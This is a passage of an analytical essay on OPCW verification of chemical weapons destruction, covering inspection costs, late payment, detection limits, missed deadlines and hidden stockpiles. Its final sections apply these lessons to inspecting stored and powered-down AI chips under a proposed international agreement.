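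In December 1997 the Conference narrowed the list. The OPCW's *Programme and Budget for 1998 and Working Capital Fund* (1997) required states to pay for interpreters only when one of the two languages was not an official language of the Convention. English and Russian are both official, so the two largest possessors no longer had to pay for interpreting between those languages.

### The salary dispute

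The May 1997 list plainly included salaries, but the Conference had agreed on it before Russia joined. Kelle traces the Russian position to August 1988, when the Soviet delegate Nazarkin told the negotiators in Geneva that the future organisation would have administrative expenses, for staff and meetings, and operational expenses, for what systematic inspection on a particular state's territory required. If inspectors' salaries counted as administrative, Russia would owe the OPCW for air fares and instruments but not for the inspectors' time.

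This position was defensible, because the OPCW pays an inspector on a permanent salary the same in Russia as in The Hague, and a tour of duty adds only the cost of travel and allowances. But the OPCW employed most of its inspectors because of the chemical weapons. Even in 2009, when industry inspections were well established, the destruction plants took up about three quarters of inspectors' time in the field.

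The Conference could not settle the matter in December 1997 and postponed it to June 1998. Kelle (1997), in *Implementation of the CWC After the Second Session of the Conference*, reported considerable concern that the new wording would let Russia refuse to pay salaries at all. He thought this would amount to amending the Convention "through the back door". The United States was also trying to keep the bill down, and its interest was more immediate because inspectors were already monitoring three American plants continuously, while Russia had not begun to destroy its stockpile.

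The Council reached a compromise at its session of 1 to 4 September 1998 (OPCW 1998), and the Conference adopted the terms that November in the OPCW's *Costs of Verification Under Articles IV and V* (1998). Possessor states would pay inspectors' salaries, but the formula kept the amounts low. The OPCW would divide an inspector's annual base salary by 365 to get a daily rate. For professional staff, the base was net salary plus a cost-of-living supplement, so it excluded items such as pension contributions, medical insurance and education grants. The OPCW would charge the same average rate for every inspector, calculated from a notional team of seven.

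Kelle (1998) reports in *CWC Update* that other delegations had wanted to divide the annual salary by working days, or by working days minus holidays. The larger possessors rejected both because dividing by fewer days gives a higher daily rate.

The table is based on an assumed salary of €73,000 a year per inspector. It divides the 13,926 inspector-days that the OPCW spent at destruction plants in 2009 by three different numbers.

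| Annual salary divided by | Daily rate | Charge for 13,926 inspector-days |
|---|---|---|
| 365 calendar days | €200 | €2.8 million |
| 220 working days | €332 | €4.6 million |
| 100 days on site | €730 | €10.2 million |

Using 365 instead of 220 would have saved the possessors about €1.8 million on their invoices that year. The cost moved to the general budget, to which the possessors also contributed. A country that pays 22 percent of the dues, as the United States has in recent years, saves only 78 cents on each euro it keeps off its invoices.

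The 365-day divisor had some logic, because an inspector on a six-week tour is away at weekends too, and the OPCW could charge for all 42 days. But somebody also has to pay inspectors for the time between tours. In its 1997 budget, the OPCW expected its inspection teams to be on site for a little over 100 days a year. The third row of the table shows the rate that would recover a full salary from 100 days. With that many days on site, even the 220-day divisor would have left more than half of the salary to the general budget.

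The possessors agreed to pay for some headquarters work. For each inspection of a destruction plant, the OPCW could bill two inspectors' time for two days of planning and two days of report writing, or eight inspector-days. For storage sites and former production facilities, it could bill three days of planning, which brought the total to ten inspector-days. If the OPCW charged for each of the 131 rotations in 2009 as a separate inspection, the extra days would have brought in about €210,000 at the rate of €200 per inspector-day. The Conference then ruled out charging for any of the other costs it had postponed, so training, the laboratory and the negotiation of facility agreements stayed in the general budget permanently.

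### What the possessors repaid

For 2004, the OPCW expected €3.9 million from possessor states for inspections, compared with €68.7 million in dues. As more plants opened, the inspection payments rose to €4.9 million in 2008, then fell slightly to €4.8 million in 2009.

These payments covered a small part of the cost. The OPCW spent €71.3 million in 2009, including €28.3 million on its inspection programme, or about €1,500 for each inspector-day in the field. The possessors repaid about €330 for each inspector-day at their plants and depots, roughly a fifth of that. They contributed somewhat more than this because they also provided some goods and services in kind. Still, the members as a whole paid for most of an activity that paragraph 16 appears to charge to the possessors.

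The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) describes states as reimbursing the "full costs" of this verification. That is a fair summary of the treaty, but the 1998 formula made it impossible in practice. The same briefing gives the American payments:

| US fiscal year | Inspection costs | Annual dues |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €3.50 million | €14.42 million |
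| 2019 | €0.35 million | €14.77 million |
| 2020 | €0.97 million | €14.77 million |
| 2021 (estimate) | €2.00 million | €14.77 million |
| 2022 (request) | €2.00 million | €14.77 million |

Inspection costs fell by 90 percent between 2018 and 2019, although the Pueblo plant was running in both years. The timing of invoices and payments probably explains much of the drop, since the American fiscal year starts in October and the OPCW's in January. Even in 2018, inspections cost the United States less than a quarter of what it paid in dues.

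All of these sums are tiny compared with the cost of destroying the weapons. At the 2009 rates, the 236,150 inspector-days that the OPCW spent at destruction plants between 1997 and 2023 would have cost about €350 million, of which the possessors would have repaid about €80 million. The United States alone spent tens of billions of dollars on destruction. In 2003 the two governments argued over $160 million in aid for the Russian plant at Shchuchye, which is more than all the possessors repaid in 26 years by this estimate. In 2007 Kelle called the amounts in the salary dispute "almost negligible" next to the whole destruction effort.

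A difference of €1.8 million a year was not negligible to the OPCW. It was about 2.5 percent of the organization's spending in 2009, and more than a third of what the possessor states repaid.

### Late payment

Possessor states were slow to pay even these reduced bills. The OPCW's accounts for 2008 and 2009 show how much money was outstanding at the end of each year:

| | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
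| Dues for the year | €68.3 million | €68.2 million |
| Unpaid dues at year-end | €2.4 million | €1.7 million |
| Inspection charges for the year | €4.9 million | €4.8 million |
| Unpaid inspection charges at year-end | €2.2 million | €3.3 million |

At the end of 2009, unpaid dues equaled 2 percent of the year's total and unpaid inspection charges 69 percent, each measured against its own annual total. Some of those inspection invoices were not yet late. If the OPCW sent them out evenly through the year, about a quarter of the annual amount would still have been within the 90-day limit on 31 December. The rest was overdue, and some of it may have been from earlier years.

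Disputes over details were one cause of late payment. A leaked cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, published by WikiLeaks, describes a 2004 proposal under which possessor states would pay every invoice in full within 90 days and tell the OPCW which items they disputed. If the two sides did not settle a dispute within a year, the state would receive the disputed amount as a credit towards future invoices. The aim was to stop minor disagreements from delaying the other 95 percent of the money. Whatever came of the proposal, late payment continued. According to the OPCW, the Conference strongly urged states to pay their overdue inspection bills in its budget decision for 2008, and it repeated the appeal for 2010.

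By 31 August 2020, unpaid inspection invoices had reached €6.6 million, according to the OPCW's *Cash Situation and the Use of the Working Capital Fund* (2020). Of this, €3.7 million had been outstanding since 2014. The OPCW had already paid for these inspections. Its general fund held €9.1 million in cash, enough for about seven weeks of its usual spending, and its reserve held another €8.1 million. It had to borrow €3.0 million from the reserve in December 2016 and €2.5 million in September 2019. Arias warned that it might have to use some or all of the reserve again before the end of 2020.

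Late dues were a larger part of the problem that year. Members still owed €15.9 million for 2020 and €4.3 million for 2019. The Conference had also cut the reserve from €9.9 million to €4.2 million in 2014 to pay for new management software, which left the OPCW more vulnerable. But the inspection debts were much older than most of the unpaid dues, and the OPCW had few ways to collect them.

Under the Convention, a member loses its vote if its arrears reach two full years of contributions. It is unclear whether inspection invoices count towards that limit. The limit for the United States would have been nearly €30 million in 2020, several times what all states together owed for inspections. The OPCW also could not realistically withdraw its inspectors from a working plant over an unpaid bill.

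### Should the inspected state pay?

The obvious argument for charging the possessor is fairness. Botswana, which joined in 1998, had no part in building the Russian and American stockpiles. The principle mattered to all the countries without chemical weapons, but the rule saved significant money for only a few rich ones. In 2020 the smallest contributors paid dues of €671 each. Adding the €4.8 million that possessors repaid in 2009 to the 2020 dues would have cost each of them another €48. Japan would have paid about €415,000 more and Germany about €295,000 more.

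One objection to charging inspected states is that it gives them a reason to want weaker inspection. Some evidence supports this. In 1997 the Conference told the Director-General to make inspections as economical as possible to reduce the burden on inspected states. A year later it endorsed using monitoring instruments to cut costs, provided verification remained effective.

The teams became much smaller than the OPCW had planned. Its 1997 budget provided for 14 people at each continuously operating plant, or six in a supporting role if the American-Russian bilateral inspections went ahead. The bilateral inspections did not go ahead, but the usual team at an American plant later carried out full verification with five people, one fewer than planned for the supporting role.

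The possessor-pays rule was not the main cause of this. The other members were covering most of the cost, so they also had a reason to want small teams, and the OPCW's general shortage of money in the early 2000s affected every kind of inspection. The possessors had little to gain financially, since having one fewer inspector at a plant all year would have saved the host about €120,000 at the 2009 average, a trivial amount for a plant of that kind. A state that wanted fewer inspectors on its military bases probably had stronger reasons than the bill. Even if all members had shared the full cost, the OPCW's budget would still have been under pressure.

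The record of late payment is a stronger objection. Charging possessors in arrears meant the OPCW was lending money to the states it inspected, and at least one of them left a debt unpaid for six years. Shared funding would have reduced this risk, since members paid their dues more reliably in 2008 and 2009. Asking possessors to pay a deposit before each year's inspections and settling the difference afterwards would also have reduced it. Paragraph 16 requires possessors to bear the cost but does not require the OPCW to charge them in arrears.

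## What constant presence established and what it missed

By the time the United States destroyed its last chemical rocket in July 2023, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that a member state had declared. For nearly all of the agent, a resident team had checked the weapons as they arrived and followed them to the agreed end-point.

The evidence for a small part of the total is weaker. The amount inspectors had confirmed by the end of 2002 included 141 tonnes that the United States destroyed after the Convention entered into force but before monitoring began, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003). The OPCW presumably relied on plant records for those. Iraq, which joined in 2009, declared weapons in two bunkers that were too dangerous to inventory in detail. According to the OPCW, Iraq took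 its list from the files of an earlier UN inspection commission.

The totals against which inspectors measured progress also changed. Excluding Iraq, member states had declared 71,316 tonnes by the end of 2008 but 71,195 tonnes a year later, although no state had withdrawn. States revised their declarations when they rechecked an inventory, found more items or got better figures for how much agent a shell held, and sometimes when inspectors found a mistake. Inspectors verified the changes they knew of up to 2002, and nothing suggests that the later revision of 121 tonnes hid a theft. But a correction and a loss can look the same on paper, so the reliability of the final figure depends on how well each revision was checked.

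### Aims, issues and uncertainties

The OPCW reported that it had met its aims at every inspection in 2008 and again in 2009. It also counted the inspections that had left something unsettled:

| | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspections | 196 | 180 |
| With issues requiring further attention | 12 | 12 |
| With uncertainties | 0 | 0 |
| Industry inspections | 200 | 208 |
| With issues requiring further attention | 9 | 9 |
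| With uncertainties | 0 | 0 |

An uncertainty is more serious than an issue requiring further attention. Under Article VIII of the Convention, the Secretariat must tell the Executive Council about "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance" that it has been unable to resolve with the state concerned. An issue requiring further attention seems to be a question the team could not resolve on site. The OPCW closed eight of the nine industry issues from 2009 by the end of that year, so most were probably minor.

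About one chemical weapons inspection in 16 ended with such an issue. The count covers depots and old factories as well as destruction plants, though rotations at plants made up about three quarters of the inspections. Twelve issues a year is believable. If inspectors had recorded none in nearly 400 inspections of old munitions and complicated machinery, it would have been reasonable to wonder whether they were writing everything down.

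"Every aim met" is a weaker result than it sounds, because when a host refused one method, inspectors could often meet the aim with another. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) describes states that regularly turned back approved equipment at the border, most often satellite positioning receivers, and offered a different way to confirm a site's location. Some hosts let equipment into the country but barred inspectors from using it at the site, for reasons other than safety.

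Inspectors also depended on the host for sample analysis. By the end of 2002, OPCW inspectors routinely used their own analytical equipment at only one destruction plant, in India. Elsewhere the host's chemists usually analysed the samples on the host's instruments while inspectors watched. An inspector trained in chemistry can catch a switched sample or a badly run test by watching, but would have more trouble noticing that someone had tampered with the instrument's software.

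Two years are a small part of a 26-year record, but the OPCW's account of the first five years is consistent with them. Fifteen destruction plants had operated by the end of 2002, and the OPCW stated that its teams had confirmed that no weapons were diverted. Inspectors had also returned to each declared depot five or six times on average and found no sign that anyone had removed weapons in violation of the rules.

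The public record shows no diversion from a destruction plant since then. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) lists the major compliance problems that the OPCW had dealt with. The list includes missing declarations, late destruction and the use of chemical weapons in Syria, but no diversion from a plant. Trapp had advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years.

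### What the inspectors did find

At depots in three states, inspectors found items they thought the owners should have declared: drained munitions, contaminated containers, training rounds, fuzes with more than one use, and parts of mobile filling stations. The states and the Secretariat settled these cases one by one. One state agreed to destroy its training rockets. Another let inspectors open a random selection of supposedly empty one-ton containers, or tag them to check later.

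These finds show that inspectors looked beyond the declared list, but they are weak evidence about cheating. A state that wanted to hide weapons would be unlikely to leave them in a depot it knew inspectors would visit.

Tagging caused a longer argument. Russia, the United States and South Korea at first limited how many stored weapons inspectors could tag for later sampling. The Secretariat proposed that all three follow the same rule of three tags for each type of munition and each type of agent in every bunker. If 5 percent of the shells in a bunker were dummies, three random tags would have only a 14 percent chance of landing on one. Like inspection at the plants, tagging was much better at exposing large substitutions than small ones.

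In one case, inspectors' presence at the plants made up for a gap in verification at the depots. For safety reasons, the United States would not let inspectors weigh its bulk containers in storage, so for a time they could not confirm how much agent the containers held. Under the eventual compromise, inspectors measured the liquid level without opening the containers and read each container's gross weight when the plant weighed it before destruction. Inspectors who visited only the depots could not have checked the weights.

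The clearest breach of the inspection rules came in 2000, when Russia began destroying Category 3 items (unfilled munitions and explosive charges) without inspectors present and without having sent the Secretariat a plan. Russia stopped immediately when the Secretariat asked, and resumed only after the Council had met at short notice and an inspection team had arrived. The stakes were low because the items contained no agent, but Russia accepted that it could not continue without inspectors.

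### Deterrence, or nothing to deter

The absence of recorded diversions has three possible explanations. The possessor states may have wanted to keep some weapons but expected the inspectors to catch them, they may never have wanted to keep any, or someone may have taken weapons without being detected.

The table shows how likely a clean record would be if inspectors had a fixed chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others:

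| Attempts at diversion | Inspectors catch 90% | Inspectors catch 50% | Inspectors catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3% | 59% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.0001% | 12% |

A clean record practically rules out 20 diversion attempts against good inspectors, but not one lucky attempt or several attempts against bad inspectors. If no state ever tried, even inattentive inspectors would have had a clean record. Learning much about the number of attempts requires knowing how likely inspectors were to catch one, and there are no known diversions from which to estimate that.

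The evidence about motives favours the second explanation, at least for the declared stocks. The United States was already destroying its weapons before the Convention entered into force, when no treaty required it to. Russia accepted foreign money for the work, and in 2002 the G8 governments promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a programme that included chemical weapons destruction. A state intent on keeping its old shells would have had little reason to invite this much outside attention. But some generals or depot commanders may not have shared their government's motives, and a few people would be enough to carry out a diversion.

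Better evidence would come from tests with known answers. The OPCW already runs these for the laboratories that analyse its samples. By the end of 2002 it had held 11 proficiency tests, with about 40 laboratories taking part. Thirteen had qualified, and three of those were suspended at the time. For a comparable test at a destruction plant, the host and a few senior OPCW officials would have to agree in secret to remove a harmless training round or falsify a log entry, then see whether the resident team noticed. After enough trials, the OPCW could calculate a detection rate for the table.

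That would measure detection but not deterrence. The best evidence of deterrence would be records or witnesses from inside a possessor state showing that officials had considered a diversion and dropped the idea because of the inspectors. Changes in the level of inspection could also provide evidence. If unexplained losses became more common when inspectors went home at night, that would suggest their presence had deterred someone. The pandemic night shifts at the American plants provide little evidence because the United States had hardly any reason to cheat by then.

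### Missing the deadlines

States openly broke the treaty by finishing late. The Convention required each state to destroy 1 percent of its Category 1 weapons within three years of 29 April 1997, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all within ten.

Destruction fell behind schedule almost from the start. By the end of 2002, the United States had destroyed 23 percent of its stockpile, against a planned 34 percent. Russia had planned to destroy 8 percent, but it did not open its first plant for Category 1 weapons, at Gorny, until 19 December 2002, and it ended the year at 0.00034 percent, or roughly 140 kg out of 40,000 tonnes. India was ahead of its plan.

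The Conference could extend the final deadline of 29 April 2007, but "in no case" beyond 29 April 2012. In December 2006 it gave Russia and the United States the full five years and gave India and South Korea shorter extensions.

| State | Final deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 29 April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | 31 December 2008 | 10 July 2008 |
| India | 28 April 2009 | 16 March 2009 |
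| Russia | 29 April 2012 | 27 September 2017 |
| United States | 29 April 2012 | 7 July 2023 |

Albania had the smallest stockpile in the table, 16 tonnes, and was the first to miss its final deadline. It told the Council two days beforehand that it would be late and never asked for an extension. Asada (2014), in *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that this was technically a violation. The reported cause was a burnt-out incinerator, and Asada suggests that Albania might have had a defence of *force majeure*, the legal excuse for a failure caused by events outside a state's control.

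The American delay was harder to excuse as bad luck, because the United States warned when it asked for its extension in 2006 that it did not expect to meet the new date either. The Conference granted the extension anyway because the treaty did not allow a longer one. By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90 percent of its stockpile and Russia 60 percent.

Libya missed the 2012 date too. It had destroyed about half of its Category 1 chemicals and 40 percent of its less dangerous Category 2 chemicals when a heating unit at its disposal station broke down in February 2011. A civil war followed, and UN sanctions kept Libya from importing parts. Libya did not resume destruction until April 2013.

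### The decision of December 2011

Member states spent more than a year negotiating over what to do when the deadline passed. One option was to amend the Convention to extend it, but Trapp argues that this would have made the breach look normal. Another was Article XII, under which the Conference can restrict the rights of a state that fails to correct a breach. Trapp recalls that this idea came up briefly before members dropped it as unwise and counterproductive.

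On 1 December 2011 the Conference adopted decision C-16/DEC.11. Russia, the United States and Libya would continue destroying their weapons under the same inspection rules and would still pay for verification. Each would submit a plan with a completion date and report regularly on its progress. The Director-General would report any missed deadline to the Council, which would meet straight after 29 April 2012. The Council would also send delegations to look at the destruction programmes, and the Conference would review progress.

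The Council's delegations went to Pueblo in 2013 and 2019 and to Kizner in 2016. These visits let ambassadors question the people running the programme about why it was late, which was outside the inspectors' job. Such short tours added little to what the resident team knew about the number of shells destroyed.

Iran objected to the decision. It wanted the Conference to recognise that there was non-compliance, report it to the United Nations, set a very short deadline for destroying what remained and hold a special meeting to review the results. It called the American position "a clear-cut case of non-compliance".

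Iran was at least mostly right about the law, since the treaty sets an absolute limit and three states exceeded it. Asada considers one possible American defence, that Article IV tells states to give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment while they destroy their weapons. But it is unclear whether that duty overrides the deadline, the United States did not explicitly rely on it, and it would not have covered Russia or Libya. Iran's practical remedy was weaker than its legal argument. It would have referred the matter to the Security Council, where Russia and the United States both have a veto, and a shorter deadline would not have sped up the construction of destruction plants.

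Asada calls the arrangement an informal non-compliance procedure and compares it with the one in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under such a procedure, a state can report that it will miss a target, and the other members help it return to compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such procedure. Asada took part in the last year and a half of the negotiations and remembers no discussion of including one, perhaps because the negotiators thought the extension rules would be enough. The decision followed the approach of a non-compliance procedure so closely that it uses the word "compliance" only twice, both times in the preamble.

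Verified progress probably made this leniency easier to accept. A state that misses a disarmament deadline may be having trouble with its furnaces or may be stalling to keep its weapons, and outsiders can go years without being able to tell which. The other members knew from the OPCW's own inspectors that Russia had destroyed about 4,000 tonnes in 2011 alone, and that inspectors were still counting the weapons left in its depots. If the only evidence had been Russian and American press releases, Iran might have found more support.

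It was not the only reason. The two main offenders were also the two most powerful possessor states, and few governments would have wanted to confront both at once. Libya received the same terms without that power, which is weak evidence against this cynical explanation. But Libya had just been through a war, and it benefited from a decision designed mainly for the other two.

Inspectors could tell from their figures that a state was making progress, but not whether it was trying hard enough. In 2012 Russia planned to finish destroying its stockpile by December 2015, but it took until September 2017. The United States planned to finish by September 2023 and did so two months early, but it had given itself more than 11 years to destroy the last tenth of its stockpile. Whether it could have gone faster depended on money, local opposition and the choice of technology.

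### Weapons that never reached a plant

All of this evidence concerns weapons that states declared. Inspectors at a destruction plant verify only what the state brings there, and three member states have given others reason to doubt that they brought everything.

Libya is the simplest case. It joined the Convention in 2004 and declared its stockpile, and OPCW inspectors visited its declared storage site for years. They missed nothing at that site, but the government had kept back other chemical weapons. These came to light only after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, when the new authorities declared them in November 2011 and February 2012. Asada treats the failure to declare them earlier as a plain violation of the duty to declare.

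Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American military strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) recounts that Syria's declared chemicals had left the country for destruction by 2014, and that the OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. Yet chemical attacks continued, and UN and OPCW investigators attributed several of them to government forces.

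Some of these attacks are stronger evidence than others that Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on Saraqib in February 2018, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, 'gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies' remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021). Using chlorine as a weapon breaks the Convention, but chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so the attack did not require a hidden stockpile. Sarin, by contrast, has to come from a weapons programme. After investigators blamed the government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, the United States and three other countries proposed that the Council treat the attack as proof that Syria's declaration had been incomplete. Russia and Iran disputed the investigation, and the Council did not reach an agreement.

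The OPCW had meanwhile set up a Declaration Assessment Team to reconstruct the history of the Syrian programme and look for omissions. The team depended on the consent of the government it was checking, and Trapp says its progress dwindled. In the summer of 2024, more than ten years after Syria joined, UN Secretary-General Guterres (2024) was still sending the Security Council OPCW reports on eliminating the programme.

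Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successors have allowed OPCW inspectors to search for what it left behind. Former staff and captured files could eventually provide the inside evidence on deterrence that is missing for the destruction plants. They might show what Syrian officials chose to leave out of their 2013 declaration, and whether they did so because they expected inspectors to look closely at everything they declared.

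The Libyan and Syrian cases give modest support to the idea that inspection deters diversion from declared sites. Both governments hid weapons they wanted to keep by not declaring them, and neither is known to have diverted weapons it had declared. The support is only modest because hiding weapons from the start would be easier than diverting them later, even if the inspectors were mediocre.

Russia's case is more disputed. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia destroyed the last of its declared weapons, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia, and German and OPCW tests found an agent of the same family. Britain blamed the Russian state for the first attack, and many Western governments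 blamed it for the second. Russia denies responsibility for both and maintains that it has destroyed all its chemical weapons.

Neither poisoning is evidence that the inspectors at Kizner or Maradykovsky overlooked something. The Russian stockpile they checked consisted of older agents such as sarin, soman, VX and lewisite. Novichok agents were not on the Convention's lists of chemicals at the time of the Salisbury poisoning, and members began the process of adding them only afterward. An assassin also needs far less agent than the measurement error at any destruction plant.

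If Russia did make the agent, it probably did so in a laboratory that no inspector had a routine reason to visit. The Convention covers such places through challenge inspections, which let one member state have inspectors sent to any site in another, declared or not. No state had requested one by the time Trapp wrote in 2019. In the case of Syria, governments seem to have feared the political risk and worried that a failed inspection would discredit the procedure. After Salisbury, Britain opened a criminal investigation and asked the Secretariat to confirm the agent's identity. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian programme, but Britain never formally raised it at the OPCW as a case of non-compliance.

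## Constant oversight of stored chips and chip destruction

AI chips are processors built to do the huge numbers of multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Their computing power is often measured in units of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and training a leading model takes thousands of such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide.

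Some authors want governments to gather most of these chips in declared places, because nobody can yet check them reliably from a distance. An owner with a government's resources could probably defeat the security features in today's chips. Inspectors therefore need physical access, which is impractical if the chips are scattered across thousands of offices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple arrangement in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This arrangement could start immediately wherever governments let the inspectors in.

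### A draft treaty from one institute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, and want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until it can be done safely. Their draft agreement has no official standing, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

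The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, much as the Secretariat does for chemical weapons. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to do that many, so the draft leaves groups of chips up to that size unmonitored. For any larger group, Article V would require each government to:

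- bring it into a declared site within 120 days, or declare the site where it already stands;
- give the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and available serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days;
- announce any transfer at least 14 days ahead, wait for approval and let inspectors watch;
- treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction.

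Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, but Article VII would place that work under continuous on-site verification. If the technical body could not tell whether chips were doing prohibited work, the site would have to switch them off. Inspectors or approved instruments would then keep checking that the chips stayed off.

### Hidden chips and other objections

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet want such an agreement. Even if they did, gathering the declared chips would not reveal the undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only this one would consolidate chips in monitored facilities. They think the control of declared chips could work, but they expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part to fail as fewer chips are needed for a violation. Satellites can reliably find a data centre with about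 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones, and hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Libya and Syria hid chemical weapons by leaving them off their declarations.

The draft proposes a mixture of intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of suspected sites. But a challenge inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

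The timetable is also doubtful. Article V allows 120 days for every group of more than 16 chips, but an appendix to the same paper allows two years for finding groups of 16 to 100. The two-year figure is more believable, since 16 H100s fit in two servers. The 16-chip threshold might also fall. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a year from now about five chips could do what 16 can do today. The draft therefore also restricts AI research, which would probably be harder to win support for than the inspections.

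Gathering chips also makes them easier to disable. The paper sees this as an advantage because it would deter a state from breaking the agreement, but a government might see the sites as targets. The paper also accepts that a state could abuse centralised AI infrastructure to control its own people, but argues that an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of this.

Others might find the draft too lenient, because a state that abandoned it would still have its chips. If governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft keeps the chips because they are useful, and in the belief that monitoring can work.

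### Checking a warehouse of unpowered chips

Suppose a declared warehouse holds 10,000 unpowered H100s in sealed crates. Inspectors would start by counting everything and checking it against the declaration, as they did at chemical depots. The OPCW text of the Convention requires states to arrange stored weapons so that inspectors can easily reach them. Access is simpler with chips because nobody needs protective clothing to open a crate.

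Every chip has a serial number, but inspectors cannot identify a chip from the printed number alone, because someone may have moved the label from another chip. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men associated with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that they filled a warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had gone. Cameras allegedly recorded one of the men and another person using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies. Prosecutors say the dummies later fooled auditors from the US Department of Commerce. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states that the company is not a defendant.

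Based on the case, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors look for tampered labels and make sure that the equipment works. They also recommend checking the credentials of the people showing inspectors round, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and have it prove its identity with a secret key built in by its maker. Inspectors would need a test bench on site to do this. Both this test and remote location checks require the chip to have power, so neither can be used to monitor a warehouse between visits.

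Inspectors could test a sample of the chips rather than all of them. The table assumes that a state has replaced some of the 10,000 chips with dummies and that inspectors switch on 300 chosen at random. The middle column uses the draft's figures for how fast H100s can train a model.

| Real chips missing | Time for them to reach the training limit | Chance that the test finds a dummy |
|---|---|---|
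| 17 | 688 days | 40% |
| 100 | 117 days | 95% |
| 1,000 | 12 days | almost 100% |

The test is least likely to catch small losses, which matter least. Inspectors would have to test about 1,600 chips to have a 95 percent chance of catching the loss of 17. They could do this with enough time, because testing a chip, unlike sampling a shell, does not require opening it.

Chips are also easier to track when they move. The draft calls for 14 days' notice of a move, compared with four hours at the chemical plants. That would give a visiting inspector time to travel to the warehouse, seal the crates, and either meet them at their destination or send a colleague. The sending and receiving sites would then compare lists of individual chip numbers instead of totals.

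### Would visits be enough?

Inspectors can recount stored chips, as they recounted shells at the chemical depots. But someone could remove a chip from the warehouse, use it for prohibited work and return it in the same condition, and even an accurate recount afterward would not reveal this.

If inspectors came every seven months, as they did at the average depot in 2009, a state could borrow about 55 H100s just after one visit and finish a training run at the limit before the next. The resulting model might not be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low, slightly below the computation used to train models near the frontier in 2025. The run would still be a clear breach, and the warehouse's records would show no sign of it.

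A chip store therefore needs seals that stay on between visits, which the system for chemical depots did not rely on. It also needs cameras on the doors and someone to respond when they show anything unusual. The Convention already has a suitable rule. When monitoring instruments show an anomaly, the Secretariat must immediately find out whether a fault or activity at the site caused it, and send inspectors at once if necessary. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of an international airport, which would make this rule workable.

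Chemical weapons depots received 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which would be too long for chip stores. Chips are safe to handle and fit in an ordinary lorry, so a state might have enough time to cover a shortage with chips from another store. The borrowed chips would have the wrong serial numbers, but someone could relabel them, and only a power-on test would reliably expose that. Inspectors could also counter such borrowing by visiting all of a state's stores on the same day.

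With these changes, visits would probably be enough for chips in crates. Resident inspectors would notice an open door sooner, but being on site would not help them tell a good dummy from a real chip. Anyone who stole the chips would need servers, power, cooling and time to install them, which would give inspectors a chance to respond to a broken seal. Theft by staff is a bigger danger than it was at the depots, because each H100 is worth about $31,000 and can be sold on the black market. But preventing theft is mainly the job of the owner's guards.

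Under Article VII, a whole data hall might be switched off with its chips still in their racks. If it held 10,000 H100s, they could reach the training limit about 28 hours after someone turned the power back on. Inspections every few months would be too infrequent to prevent this, and even 12 hours' travel would use up much of that time. Chemical plants had to give 14 days' notice of a restart, but the same rule would offer little protection here because a data hall could restart within a day without telling anyone.

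A sealed meter on the power supply would help, because 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts and a restart would show up almost at once. But a hidden generator could bypass the meter, so it would be better to make restarting slow. Inspectors could have the network and power cables removed and lock them under seal elsewhere, or have the chips taken out and crated. Until that was done, inspectors would need to be in the hall day and night. Afterwards, visits would be enough, as at the warehouse.

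### What "destroyed" should mean for a chip

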